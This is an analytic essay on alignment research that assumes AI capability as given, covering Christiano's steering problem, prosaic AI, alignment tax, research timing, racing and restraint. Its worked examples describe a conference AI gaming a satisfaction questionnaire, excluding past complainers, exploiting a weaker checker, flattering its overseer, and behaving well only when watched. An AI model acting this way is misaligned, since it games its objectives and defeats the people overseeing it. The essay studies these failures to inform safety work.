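# Alignment research that takes AI capability as given

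## What it means to take capability as given

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to get AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Most AI research instead tries to make systems more capable, for example at predicting, planning, writing code or proving theorems. Some alignment researchers take capability as given, which means they assume that a system with some stated ability exists or soon will. They leave building it to others and study only how to make it do what someone wants.

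People who argue about the practice mostly argue about three questions. The first is why researchers should assume a capability that may not have been built yet. The second is what researchers give up when they choose between alignment work and capability work, especially in universities, where money and computing power are scarce. The third is whether work done under that assumption will still hold for the systems that are actually built.

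### Capability and alignment

Paul Christiano's *The Steering Problem* (2014) gives the example of an AI that runs an academic conference. Suppose the AI can bargain with hotels, match papers to reviewers and forecast attendance as well as any professional. Someone still has to tell it what a good conference is, and the obvious ways of doing so all have defects. The organisers could write down exactly what they want, but their requirements are so many and so varied that the list would take very long to write and might never be finished. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers, but then it will never do better than those organisers did, and will probably do worse unless somebody explains which features of their work mattered and why. Or they could tell it to maximise attendees' satisfaction, but the result then depends on how they measure satisfaction. A thorough evaluation makes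 the conference much more expensive, while a cheap questionnaire leads the AI to aim for high questionnaire scores, whether or not attendees are satisfied.

Capability is how well a system can perform the tasks someone gives it, whatever it is trying to do. A system is aligned if it is trying to do what its users or designers intend. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano uses the more specific term "intent alignment" for this. The conference AI is very capable, and the organisers' only difficulty is with its alignment.

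This definition is deliberately narrow. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano describes an assistant who goes out to buy apples for an employer who actually prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what the employer wanted and was only wrong about which fruit that was. More knowledge would make the assistant better, but not more aligned. By the same reasoning, a conference AI that books a lakeside hotel because it falsely believes the chair loves lakes is aligned but mistaken. An AI that correctly represents that the chair wants frank feedback, but sends the questionnaire only to people who enjoyed themselves, is misaligned even if the event runs smoothly.

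Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make nearly the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They reserve "misalignment" for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, they class that as a mistake. Their remedies for mistakes include improving the system's capabilities. For misalignment, they propose better oversight and training, with a second layer of security measures in case the training fails.

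Christiano admits that his definition is extremely imprecise. Nobody has settled what "trying" means for a machine-learning system. He thinks it is wrong to equate a system's motives with the objective its developers trained it on, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness but humans do not therefore aim to maximise it. "What the operator wants" is, if anything, harder to define. And if a very weak system cannot recognise or communicate with its operator, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned with that operator. So anyone studying alignment in this sense has to assume that the system has at least some capability.

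### Three forms of the supposition

Researchers suppose capability in three main ways.

Some researchers suppose they have a human-level ability as a black box, with a guarantee about its outputs but no assumptions about how it works inside. For the conference, the box might take any statement, such as "more than four hundred people will register", and return a probability that is never predictably worse than an experienced organiser's. Christiano's steering problem is the question of what one could build out of such boxes. As he says himself, this approach leaves out the fact that real AI research produces tangled sets of related abilities, with a lot of internal structure and no simple guarantees.

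Others suppose unlimited computing power. The reference article *Unbounded analysis* describes this method as working out how a program would behave when running it would take a physically impossible amount of computing power. The purpose is to learn whether a problem has a solution in principle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which specialises in this kind of technical research, picks problems by asking what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. Its best-known example is a Jupiter-sized computer that has to make as much diamond as possible. With such a computer, the conference organisers could examine every possible schedule, but they would still need a way to say which is best. This approach leaves out practical methods, and because nobody can run the code, some errors that a failed run would expose go unnoticed.

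The remaining form supposes that advanced AI comes from scaling up today's methods. This is usually called prosaic AI, meaning advanced AI that involves no new ideas about how intelligence works. In the conference example, the AI would be a larger version of today's language models, trained for longer and given access to email and a booking system. Shah and colleagues make this supposition the first of their core assumptions. Their "current paradigm" includes more computation and data, learning and search as ways of turning these into abilities, algorithmic innovations that use them more efficiently, and the tools and software around a model. This form excludes a change of paradigm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates evolutions of the current approach, such as getting past the fixed amount of text that a model can attend to at once, from shifts such as completely novel architectures or optimisation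 procedures, and treats the shifts as much harder to predict.

The box with a perfect guarantee and the computer the size of Jupiter are idealisations. Nobody expects to be given either, so the fair test is whether assuming them helps. The prosaic form is a forecast, which could turn out to be wrong. Shah and colleagues consider two ways this might happen. If progress within the current paradigm slows to a crawl, much of their research loses its relevance, but so does most of the danger it addresses. They take the second possibility more seriously, because if a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of their plans no longer apply and the danger remains.

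Researchers who take capability as given also have to specify how capable they assume the AI is, because a method that works at one level may fail at a higher one. Shah and colleagues address systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work.

### Fixing capability in the analysis and restraining it in the world

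Assuming a level of AI capability for the sake of argument is different from restraining AI development, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, calls "capability restraint". His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes how a company that is ahead of its rivals can spend its lead on safety work, how a company can slow down even though it will fall behind, and how many actors can slow down together under regulation or a treaty. Firms and governments do these things. A researcher who writes "suppose an AI that can run a conference" hasn't slowed anyone down or taken a position on whether anyone should slow down.

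Safety research and restraint are compatible, and Carlsmith thinks each depends on the other. Safety research takes time, which restraint can provide. He supports a large effort on restraint but disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to give up on technical progress and work almost exclusively on slowing development. Another of his essays, *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, separates "avoiding" the problem, by not building superintelligent agents, from "handling" it. Avoidance lasts only as long as somebody keeps such agents from being built. Once that fails, people either handle the problem or fail to, and research that takes capability as given is preparation for handling it.

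Researchers can take capability as given and still expect it to grow. Shah and colleagues plan for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and they expect to revise the plan as evidence comes in.

### Suppositions that make the task harder, and ones that make it easier

Researchers make their own task harder when they assume that the conference AI is far more able than the committee that supervises it. Shah and colleagues assume that no fundamental barrier would stop AI at human level, which they call "no human ceiling", and they infer that supervision gets harder the further a system's ability exceeds its overseer's. Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* describes one way this happens. Designers often add restrictions so that the best way for a system to reach its goal has a side effect they like, and a more capable system then finds a way around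 the restrictions. For example, if the designers forbid the conference AI to alter the questionnaire answers, a modest system can raise its marks only by improving the conference. A more capable one may work out that opening a free bar an hour before the questionnaire goes round would also raise its marks and would cost less.

Assuming that good behaviour will carry over to new situations, by contrast, assumes away a large part of the problem. The conference AI might behave impeccably while learning its job on workshops of fifty people, and still behave badly when it has to run a congress of ten thousand during an airport strike. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* grants that plans for pointing an AI at human values would give only a loose initial alignment, within the range of situations that training covered. It treats whether that alignment survives further learning, self-modification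 or unfamiliar circumstances as a separate problem that still needs analysis. Shah and colleagues accept that oversight during training has the same limit, since it reaches only the actions a system produces there. They respond by widening the training with cases likely to induce failures and monitoring the system afterwards, rather than simply assuming that good behaviour carries over.

They do make a different simplifying assumption, called approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort rise gradually. That lets them test their methods as systems improve and catch a false assumption before it becomes dangerous. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, because research effort could itself accelerate.

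The consequences of a successful objection depend on which kind of assumption it refutes. If a critic shows that no AI will outclass the programme committee for decades, researchers who prepared for such an AI solved a harder problem than they needed to and wasted effort, possibly a lot of it. If the critic shows that good behaviour in small workshops does not carry over to large congresses, any assurance that relied on it carrying over is worthless, and a system that people believed safe may not be. "You are assuming too much about AI" can mean either objection, but only the second undermines a safety claim.

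Researchers can assume ability in the system being supervised, which makes their problem harder, or in their own tools, which makes it easier. The black box and the unlimited computer mostly function as tools. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) treats unlimited computing power as a relaxation, the mathematician's term for dropping a constraint from a problem. Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem cannot be harder. A solution that needs unlimited computing power may therefore be of little practical use, but a problem that nobody can solve even with it is a good candidate for the hard part. In reply to a reader, johnswentworth adds that one algorithm's failure is not enough to identify the hard part, because the researcher is free to use a different algorithm.

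For the same reason, assuming that the AI is very capable is not automatically the cautious choice. Garrabrant considers what happens when a method that needs a strong system gets a weaker one. His example is a system that acts on its predictions of what humans would approve of. If its predictions are perfect, it does only what they would approve of, but if they are poor, the errors can compound until it is pursuing something that looks random. He also considers systems whose parts improve at different rates. If one component proposes conference plans and another looks for flaws in them, a proposer that becomes more capable than the checker may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A good alignment proposal would keep working under all of these changes, or at least fail gracefully, though Garrabrant allows that researchers may have to depend on some that do not.

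### Costs and side effects

The capability gap is the difference in ability between a system and whoever supervises it. The gap is wide when, for example, an AI compares ten thousand conference schedules and the committee supervising it has time to read three. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, reliably judge or train a stronger system. Shah and colleagues call their version amplified oversight, which uses AI systems to help with the judging.

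The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one of the same kind. If the aligned conference AI takes a week longer than an unaligned rival because it has to check with the chair before every large commitment, the tax is that week. Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get people to pay it, by persuading individual developers or by helping groups of them coordinate so that none loses out by paying alone. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing existing algorithms that are easier to align or by making the others more alignable. Technical research mostly contributes to the second. The size of the tax for a given system and method is an empirical matter, and it could be zero.

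A capability externality is an advance in general capability that alignment or safety research causes as a side effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains it with three models. A researcher starts from model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Model B gets the better score and is otherwise no more capable than A. Model C also gets the better score but is more capable in general, and that increase is the externality. For example, a team has built a model C if it teaches the conference AI to understand what organisers want and this also makes the AI a better planner for any purpose. Hendrycks and Mazeika say the extra capability has mixed effects on safety and is not bad in itself, so a better safety score no longer establishes that the system is safer overall.

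Some critics think model C is the normal case. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* holds that most research that helps people point AIs at a goal probably also helps make AIs more capable. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Only evidence from particular methods can settle how often this happens and how much difference it makes.

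Differential progress is improvement in safety beyond what rising capability would have brought anyway. Suppose each new generation of conference AI makes fewer double bookings simply because it plans better. A method that cuts double bookings by that same amount is not differential progress, but one that stops the AI gaming its questionnaire is, if greater ability alone would not have done so. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to demonstrate such progress by reporting two measurements, one of the safety property and one of something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. They apply this to anomaly detection, the task of identifying inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate ordinary image classifiers also tend to detect anomalies better, so some of the improvement comes with capability. But researchers can also improve detection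 without raising accuracy much. This shows that differential progress is possible for one safety property of image classifiers, but it doesn't show how often alignment research achieves it.

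## The arguments for and against starting from assumed capability

Researchers who assume a capability and work only on alignment give four main reasons. They argue that other people will build the capability anyway, and that some of the research takes so long that it has to begin before the capability arrives. They also argue that working out how to steer an AI need not make it arrive sooner, and that if today's methods are enough to produce advanced AI, people can already study how to align it. Some critics dispute individual reasons. Others reject the whole approach because they think people can choose to slow capability development or that alignment is the wrong goal.

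### Other people will build the capability

One argument for this approach is based on division of labour. Companies, governments and universities will go on making AI more capable whether or not any one researcher joins them, and a more capable system does not come with a way to make it do what people want. If both claims are true and few people work on alignment, one more researcher will probably do more good there than in capability research.

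In 2014 Christiano estimated that there was perhaps one thousand to ten thousand times as much basic AI research as research directly relevant to steering. *The Steering Problem* argues that because almost nobody is working on steering, his other reasons for working on it can be fairly weak and still be sufficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five thousand people work on capability and five on steering. One more person would add 20% to the steering effort but only 0.02% to the capability effort. The larger percentage matters only if a steering researcher can make progress at all.

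Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has chosen his own research along these lines. In *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, he asks how people could safely use an AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, if somebody invented one by reverse-engineering or reinventing algorithms like the human brain's. *My AGI Threat Model* describes the kind of system he expects. Three of its parts learn: a world-model that predicts what will happen, a value function that scores how desirable that would be, and a planner that uses both to choose actions. Programmers also supply a reward function, whose signals train the value function.

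Byrnes wants to know what reward function would keep a system under human control however powerful its learning parts become, and he allows that the answer may be some new concept that replaces reward functions altogether. He says orders of magnitude more people work on the learning parts than on the reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he complains that most researchers in reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) and in brain-inspired AI don't even have a proposal. He makes an exception for rewards that help a system learn, such as a bonus for exploring something new, because capability researchers already develop those. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* also calls the choice of training signals "deeply underexplored", but it draws on Byrnes, so it isn't independent confirmation. All of these are impressions from people who want more work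 on the subject, and Christiano's ratio is twelve years old.

One objection is that customers want AI that does what they ask, so developers have a commercial reason to do alignment work themselves. Byrnes expects that pressure to come late. A reward as simple as "get correct answers on these math problems" produces an AI that is useless as a household robot or consumer product but good enough for researchers to publish papers, win funding and improve the learning algorithms further. When they do turn to the reward function, he expects most of them to improvise, for instance by rewarding a system whenever a human approves of its text.

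Developers have since done much of this work. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) describes training on human preferences and on written principles as practical engineering, though he doubts that either is enough. So the market does pay for alignment that customers can notice. The division-of-labour argument is more convincing for failures they can't notice, such as a system that behaves well only when it expects to be checked.

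### Steering research need not speed capability up

A researcher who treats an ability as a black box learns nothing that would help anyone improve that ability, so at least some alignment research can proceed without speeding up the development of the systems it is meant for. Byrnes tries to make a similar distinction within ordinary machine learning, between rewards that make a system learn better and rewards that make it controllable.

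Alignment research can speed up capability even if it contains no ideas about intelligence. An AI that does what customers ask sells better, and the income pays for larger systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both safety and general capability, but comparing models on these measures would not detect this effect, because it comes from the company having more money to spend. The size of the effect depends on how much the alignment method adds to the product's value, and on whether developers would soon have found the method anyway.

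Defenders can reply that the argument claims only that steering research *need not* speed up capability, and purely theoretical work is a fair example. But theoretical work avoids the objection because it is far removed from real systems, which also makes its results less certain to apply to them. Researchers who work on real models get more relevant results but run a higher risk of advancing capability as a side effect, so they need evidence about whether their particular method does so.

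### Research that extra staff cannot shorten

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares some research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of each storey before starting the next. He calls this property serial depth. If alignment research has a lot of it, and nobody can say when the capability will arrive, researchers should start early, because those who wait may be unable to find a solution in time, however many people they hire.

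Christiano makes the same argument with the saying that nine women can't make a baby in one month. He thinks a few people working for a long time may be more efficient than many working briefly, even though those who start early know less. In 2014 he didn't expect anyone to reproduce human abilities within the next few decades. But he pointed out that fifteen years was a fifth of the history of modern computing, and that this history was too short to support a confident forecast.

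Ord is less certain about serial depth than about any other effect he discusses, and the examples he knows from the business literature span a couple of years at most. He weighs it against what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn that AI was not the main danger, that she picked the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He thought early labour might be worth ten times as much if it went into choosing a direction or bringing in other people. He would still do some technical work early, mainly to find out whether the risk is credible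 and to attract academics to the subject.

The numbers in this example are invented. An alignment problem needs ten years of sequential work, however many people work on it. The capability is equally likely to arrive after eight years or after fifteen. The table gives the number of years people would have the capability without a solution.

| When the work starts | Capability after 8 years | Capability after 15 years | Average |
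|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| In 5 years | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| When the capability arrives | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the alignment research takes ten years and the capability arrives after eight, starting immediately still leaves two dangerous years before the research is finished. Waiting for the capability before starting leaves ten.

The result changes if early researchers are nearsighted and may choose the wrong problem. Let *p* be the probability that they do so, discover the mistake only when the capability arrives, and have to start again from nothing. Suppose also that a team that waits five years always picks the right problem. Starting now then leaves an average of (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 10 = 1 + 9*p* dangerous years. Waiting leaves 3.5, so it is better when *p* exceeds about 0.28. But if the early researchers discover their mistake within five years and switch to the right problem,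 they finish no later than the team that waited and lose only their labour. The case for starting early is therefore much stronger for research in which mistakes are found quickly.

The argument also depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence. If only two of the ten years must be, and extra staff can do the rest in parallel, a team that starts in five years will finish in year seven, before either arrival date. Two years is about the scale of Ord's business examples. Neither Ord nor Christiano has a measurement of how much alignment research must be sequential, so I would not put much weight on the argument.

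Even so, it is a reason to do some of the work early, because a mistake about serial depth does more harm when the capability arrives soon.

Expected dates for advanced AI have moved closer since 2014. Ord then relied on a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years. A nearer date makes nearsightedness less of a problem, but it also leaves less time for slow research to finish. Ord recommends spreading effort across the possible dates. Foundational research, doctorates and new research fields are mostly less useful than quicker projects if AI arrives within three years, but they can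 be very valuable if it takes longer. His example is AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was still trying to found as a field ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners.

### If known methods are enough

Ord worries that nobody can yet see what they should be preparing for, but Christiano argues that people may already know the methods that will produce AGI. In 2016 he put the chance of such "prosaic AI" at more than 10%. He argued that nobody had a way of aligning it that was ready to implement, and that building it would not provide one. Developers would learn details, such as which architecture works best, but by definition nothing fundamentally new. He concluded that researchers could study its alignment nearly as well in advance, although having the finished system might make them several times more efficient. He thought this work should probably be the field's largest focus.

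He also worked out a limit on how much productivity researchers could lose by not knowing the details. Suppose an alignment method depends completely on some unknown detail, and researchers assume the most likely possibility, which has probability *p*. They will be right with probability *p*, so knowing the detail in advance could have made their work at most 1/*p* times as productive. If the most likely of several candidate architectures has a 40% chance, the factor is at most 2.5. This kind of ignorance could cause the tenfold loss Ord had in mind only if the most likely possibility had at most a 10% chance. Ord's figure also includes other losses, such as duplicated work and the lack of better tools.

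Known methods might still not be enough to build AGI. Christiano replies that whatever AGI people build will probably use many of the same techniques, and so raise many of the same problems. He adds that known methods are most likely to be enough if AGI arrives soon, which is also when alignment work matters most. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times more important if AI came within fifteen years than if it came later. In a recent essay, Ord thinks it is already debatable whether current systems count as AGI, which makes the 10% look cautious. But he notes that large language models and the transformer architecture behind them did not exist nine years earlier, and he advises people who plan for later dates to be less keen on approaches tailored to today's technology.

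Some researchers at MIRI accept that prosaic AI may arrive but doubt that anyone can align it. They think people would first need to understand intelligence far more deeply. Christiano answers that a problem is very hard to prove unsolvable, because the proof has to rule out every method anyone might think of. If prosaic alignment is infeasible, he would want to know early, since people could not work out alignment after building the system and would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. This is a good reason to investigate the question, though it does not make success more likely.

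### Preparing for the wrong system

Andrew Ng, who has built AI systems at Google and at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. In the interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said the danger was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, so he didn't know how to work on it productively. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that translation systems had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

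In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thinks Ng's analogy is wrong. People are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable, so a closer comparison would be a project to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

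Russell answers the point about distance, and the forecasts Ord collects have since made "hundreds of years" look much too long. But he doesn't answer the point about productivity. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas Ng's complaint was that he could not tell what he would be working on. Christiano's prosaic argument is the better reply because it is about a kind of system that people can study now. Ng remains unconvinced by the wider concern, and called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*.

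A related objection is that researchers cannot start by simply supposing that a superhuman AI exists, because how developers build a system affects what it will do. Byrnes, for example, assumes that the system keeps learning after release, so its concepts keep changing. It might be scrupulously helpful for seven years, then read a philosophy book, reorganise its picture of the world and stop valuing human lives above those of ants. This failure would be much harder to produce if developers stopped the learning at release. Any claim about what an assumed AI would want therefore needs an account of how it learned.

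Other claims depend less on the system's history. The conference organisers would struggle to write down everything they want from a conference however their AI was built. A theorist can also assume algorithms with certain properties, work out how to build an aligned system from them, and translate the method to real systems once they exist. With deep learning the translation may fail, because researchers do not understand a trained network's computation well enough to say which part of it corresponds to the assumed algorithm. A reasonable test of a claim is to change the assumed history of the system and see whether the conclusion still follows.

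MIRI's objection is different. It says researchers assume away the hard part of the problem. In 2022 a member of its staff wrote that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment relied on optimistic assumptions, for example that alignment would generalise to new situations as well as capability does. If those assumptions are false in what he called "mainline reality", the research can't help. He preferred research that was unlikely to succeed but would really help if it did. Each added assumption also makes the research less likely to apply. For illustration, if it depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is one in eight.

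In a partial reply, Carlsmith separates the technical difficulty of alignment, which people can't change, from their competence in dealing with it, which they can. Nobody knows how difficult the problem is, so research that would succeed only on a moderately hard version still raises the chance of success. He agrees with MIRI that the problem may be extremely hard, and he is disturbed that so many approaches seem to imply that, if it is, the plan is to die. Avoiding convenient assumptions hasn't been enough for MIRI either. By 2022 its leaders thought their past research had failed, or was at best too slow for the time they expected to have.

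### Capability as a choice

The division-of-labour argument assumes that others will build the capability anyway. That assumption holds for most individual researchers, but companies and governments decide how fast AI develops, and they could decide differently.

In Carlsmith's picture of AI safety, a developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation estimates where both are and forecasts where they will be, and capability restraint holds development back when it would otherwise leave the range. He compares this to an expedition through a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress),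 a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until they have cleared the way (capability restraint). Research that takes capability as given mostly contributes to safety progress. That progress is little use if developers won't hold back when they need to, and one careful developer can't protect everyone from a careless rival.

Supporters of racing think that states have no real choice but to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out their reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this leaves out much of the danger, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe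 more likely, including nuclear instability, and the winner may not end up able to dominate the loser.

Suppose, for illustration, that the added danger reduces a state's payoff by 1.5 whenever it races. Racing alone then brings 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. If its rival races, racing brings 0.5 and holding back still brings nothing. So a state should now race only if it expects its rival to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that nobody can be certain a rival will race, and that states can influence each other's expectations through cooperation and perhaps through careful deterrence.

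Restraint also gives alignment researchers more time. In the worked example, delaying the capability from year eight to year ten would give researchers who started immediately enough time to finish. They can still assume that a system exists, as long as they don't conclude that it is inevitable.

Supporters of racing counter, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that alignment research may depend on the most capable AI, because results from weaker systems may not carry over and strong systems could do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing capability also slows alignment, and two extra years help less than they seem to. Christiano's claim that researchers can do most of the work in advance counts against this argument. People who disagree about slowing down partly disagree about how much they can learn from existing systems.

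In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI called for a halt to all AI development until somebody solves the alignment problem. Ending such a halt would require alignment research. Carlsmith makes a similar point about a global pause, which he treats as an intermediate stage from which people would still have to find a path to safety.

### Whether alignment is the right goal

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, objects to the idea that people can solve alignment and then rely on it. He argues that nobody has defined alignment well, that nobody can guarantee it in general, and that it would not be enough to make society safe.

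Großmann argues that alignment is hard to define because human values differ between people, conflict, and change over time, partly because of AI itself. People who talk to AI systems every day may become more willing to accept them as agents, and then judge them by that new standard. He also warns against calling an AI misaligned whenever something goes wrong. An AI that invented the transformer architecture in 2000 might have done what its users intended, even if transformers later caused great harm. Christiano's narrow definition of alignment avoids many of these problems because it doesn't require an agreed list of human values or depend on a system's distant consequences. Großmann accepts that people can, in principle, test a system against a target they fixed beforehand. But intentions are ambiguous and nobody can observe them directly, a difficulty Christiano had already admitted.

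Großmann bases his claim about guarantees partly on a proof by Ayushi Agarwal that no procedure can decide, for every system able to run arbitrary programs, whether it meets a given alignment requirement on all possible inputs. This rules out a universal test, but it doesn't stop a developer from building a particular system that she can check, just as programmers write many programs that provably finish although no procedure can decide this for every program. Großmann concedes that such worst-case results leave room for success in restricted settings, but he is concerned with AI released into open-ended conditions, where monitors miss things and training rewards only approximate what people want.

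Carlsmith's approach is the best available answer here because it does not need a guarantee. He warns that people who concentrate on "provably safe" systems may underinvest in less rigorous methods that work. Großmann replies that rare failures add up. A hypothetical AI that fails once in a million uses, and is used a hundred million times a day, would fail a hundred times a day. People can live with that if each failure is a rude answer, but not if a single failure could be irreversible. Approximate alignment can therefore be good enough for some uses and far too weak for others.

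Großmann is most persuasive when he argues that alignment is not enough. Police departments that send more officers to an area record more crime there, so a system that learns from those records may send even more, though no one intended it to. He also cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, who built groups of AI agents from models trained to follow the same written principles. The groups met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann grants that none of the studies he cites on groups of agents showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned initially. Still, many alignment researchers could accept his conclusion. Carlsmith calls for risk evaluation and restraint as well as safety progress, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the misuse of aligned AI, and a gradual loss of human control to it, as dangers in their own right.

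Großmann concludes that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures people already need, and that people should invest now in making institutions more resilient. He says that alignment research has value and asks for scrutiny of its opportunity cost, but he doesn't estimate it. An estimate would have to compare what one more researcher or million dollars would achieve in alignment and in resilience. Assessing the division-of-labour argument requires the same comparison, which would favour Großmann's side if resilience work turned out to be more neglected and at least as tractable.

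## Theory that assumes human-level abilities

Christiano's *The Steering Problem*, written in 2014 and reposted in abridged form in 2018, asks whether programmers who could use human-level mental abilities as black boxes could write a program as useful as a human who has those abilities and wants to help. Theorists have since applied much the same method to AI systems that debate each other and to systems that know more than they report. They assume an ability, state what it guarantees, and then try to prove that a way of supervising the AI works or find a case where it fails.

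### Hugh and the black boxes

Christiano measures ability against one imagined person, Hugh. Each black box matches Hugh at some mental task. A question-answerer gives probabilities that are never predictably worse than Hugh's, so it may do worse on a particular question, but nobody can say in advance which one. An online learner sees a series of labelled examples and predicts the next label. After any series, its prediction must be at least as good as Hugh's on average. A reinforcement learner acts in the world and receives rewards. After any series of observations, its future reward must be at least as high as Hugh's would be, averaged over the situations it might be in given those observations. Hugh may use a computer, for example to turn raw camera data into a picture.

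These guarantees cover the boxes' skill but not their goals, if they have any. The programmers have to supply the rest, and Christiano needed a way to tell whether they had succeeded without first defining what makes a conference, or anything else, good, so he compared projects. Suppose the conference committee has a plan that consults Hugh three hundred times, about hotels, reviewers and the timetable. A program is as useful as Hugh for running conferences if anyone can efficiently convert every such plan into one that consults the program instead. The new plan must not take much longer, use much more computing power or human labour, or have significant extra side effects.

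The limit on human labour rules out a program that asks a person to approve every decision. In the fuller version of *The Steering Problem*, Christiano accepts that human approval is a reasonable solution while AI systems are weak. But he asks readers to imagine a million people overseeing a billion machines, or a physics undergraduate overseeing a team of world-class physicists.

Christiano's simplest way of dealing with motivation is to require the program to be as useful as any human, Hugh, whose skills the boxes match. Some people with those skills would be lazy or have plans of their own, but others would care about the conference as much as the committee does. The program has to be as useful as the most helpful of them, so nobody has to define good motivation. It also has to improve when the boxes do. Once the boxes are better than any human, there is no Hugh to compare with, so Christiano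 instead asks for a small alignment tax, meaning that the system should serve its owner's interests and be nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system anyone could build from the same abilities.

### Building a conference organiser

Suppose the programmers have only a Hugh-level question-answerer. Their first design maximises a satisfaction score. The program lists possible plans for the conference and queries the question-answerer for the probability that attendees' average rating would exceed four out of five under each plan. It then carries out the plan with the highest probability.

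To use invented numbers, the box might give 70% for a plan that admits everyone who applies in time, and 85% for the same plan with a rule for quietly refusing anyone who complained last year. The program adopts the rule. The box's guarantee holds, since the ratings would be higher, but a Hugh who cared about the conference would not have done this. If the committee forbade the program to refuse applicants for complaining, the program would pick whichever remaining plan scored best, perhaps one that drops an unpopular but necessary session on research fraud.

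The second design uses a rule from Christiano's *Approval directed agents*. The program estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A box that only returns probabilities is enough to calculate this. If Hugh rates actions from 0 to 10 in whole numbers, the program can get from the box the probability that he would give at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10, and add the ten probabilities to get the expected rating. Hugh would presumably give the rule against complainers a low rating, so the program would reject it even if nobody had foreseen it.

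This design also gives the program less reason to flatter Hugh. Suppose flattery would add two points to every rating he gives, but he would still rate an honest report one point above flattery. The program sends the honest report, because flattery would raise both ratings equally.

The rule still needs a definition of "at length". *Abstract approval-direction* states the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximises *V(a)*, the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* good upon reflection, and notes that a formal version has to define both "the operator" and "upon reflection". Hugh might change his mind about a hotel contract after a day, and again after a month with a lawyer. The box's guarantee doesn't help, because it only ensures that the box's guess about what he would conclude after a month is as good as his own guess now. The box could miss a bad clause that he would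 find if he spent the month reading.

The program may also take too long. The box rates actions but does not propose them, so the program has to find candidates itself. To write a 200-word email from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it could query the box about every possible next word, which would take ten million queries. It could instead query whether the next word Hugh would most approve of is in the first half of the dictionary and keep halving the range until one word is left, which takes about sixteen queries a word, or 3,200 for the email. Christiano assumes that consulting a box takes as long as consulting Hugh, and Hugh could have just written the email, so even the faster method may fail his test.

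An AI that does what a helpful human would do, instead of what the human would approve of, is again subject to the limits of imitation. Predicting people is also hard, so Alice may do worse by doing what she thinks Bob would do than by using her own judgment, no matter how clever Bob is.

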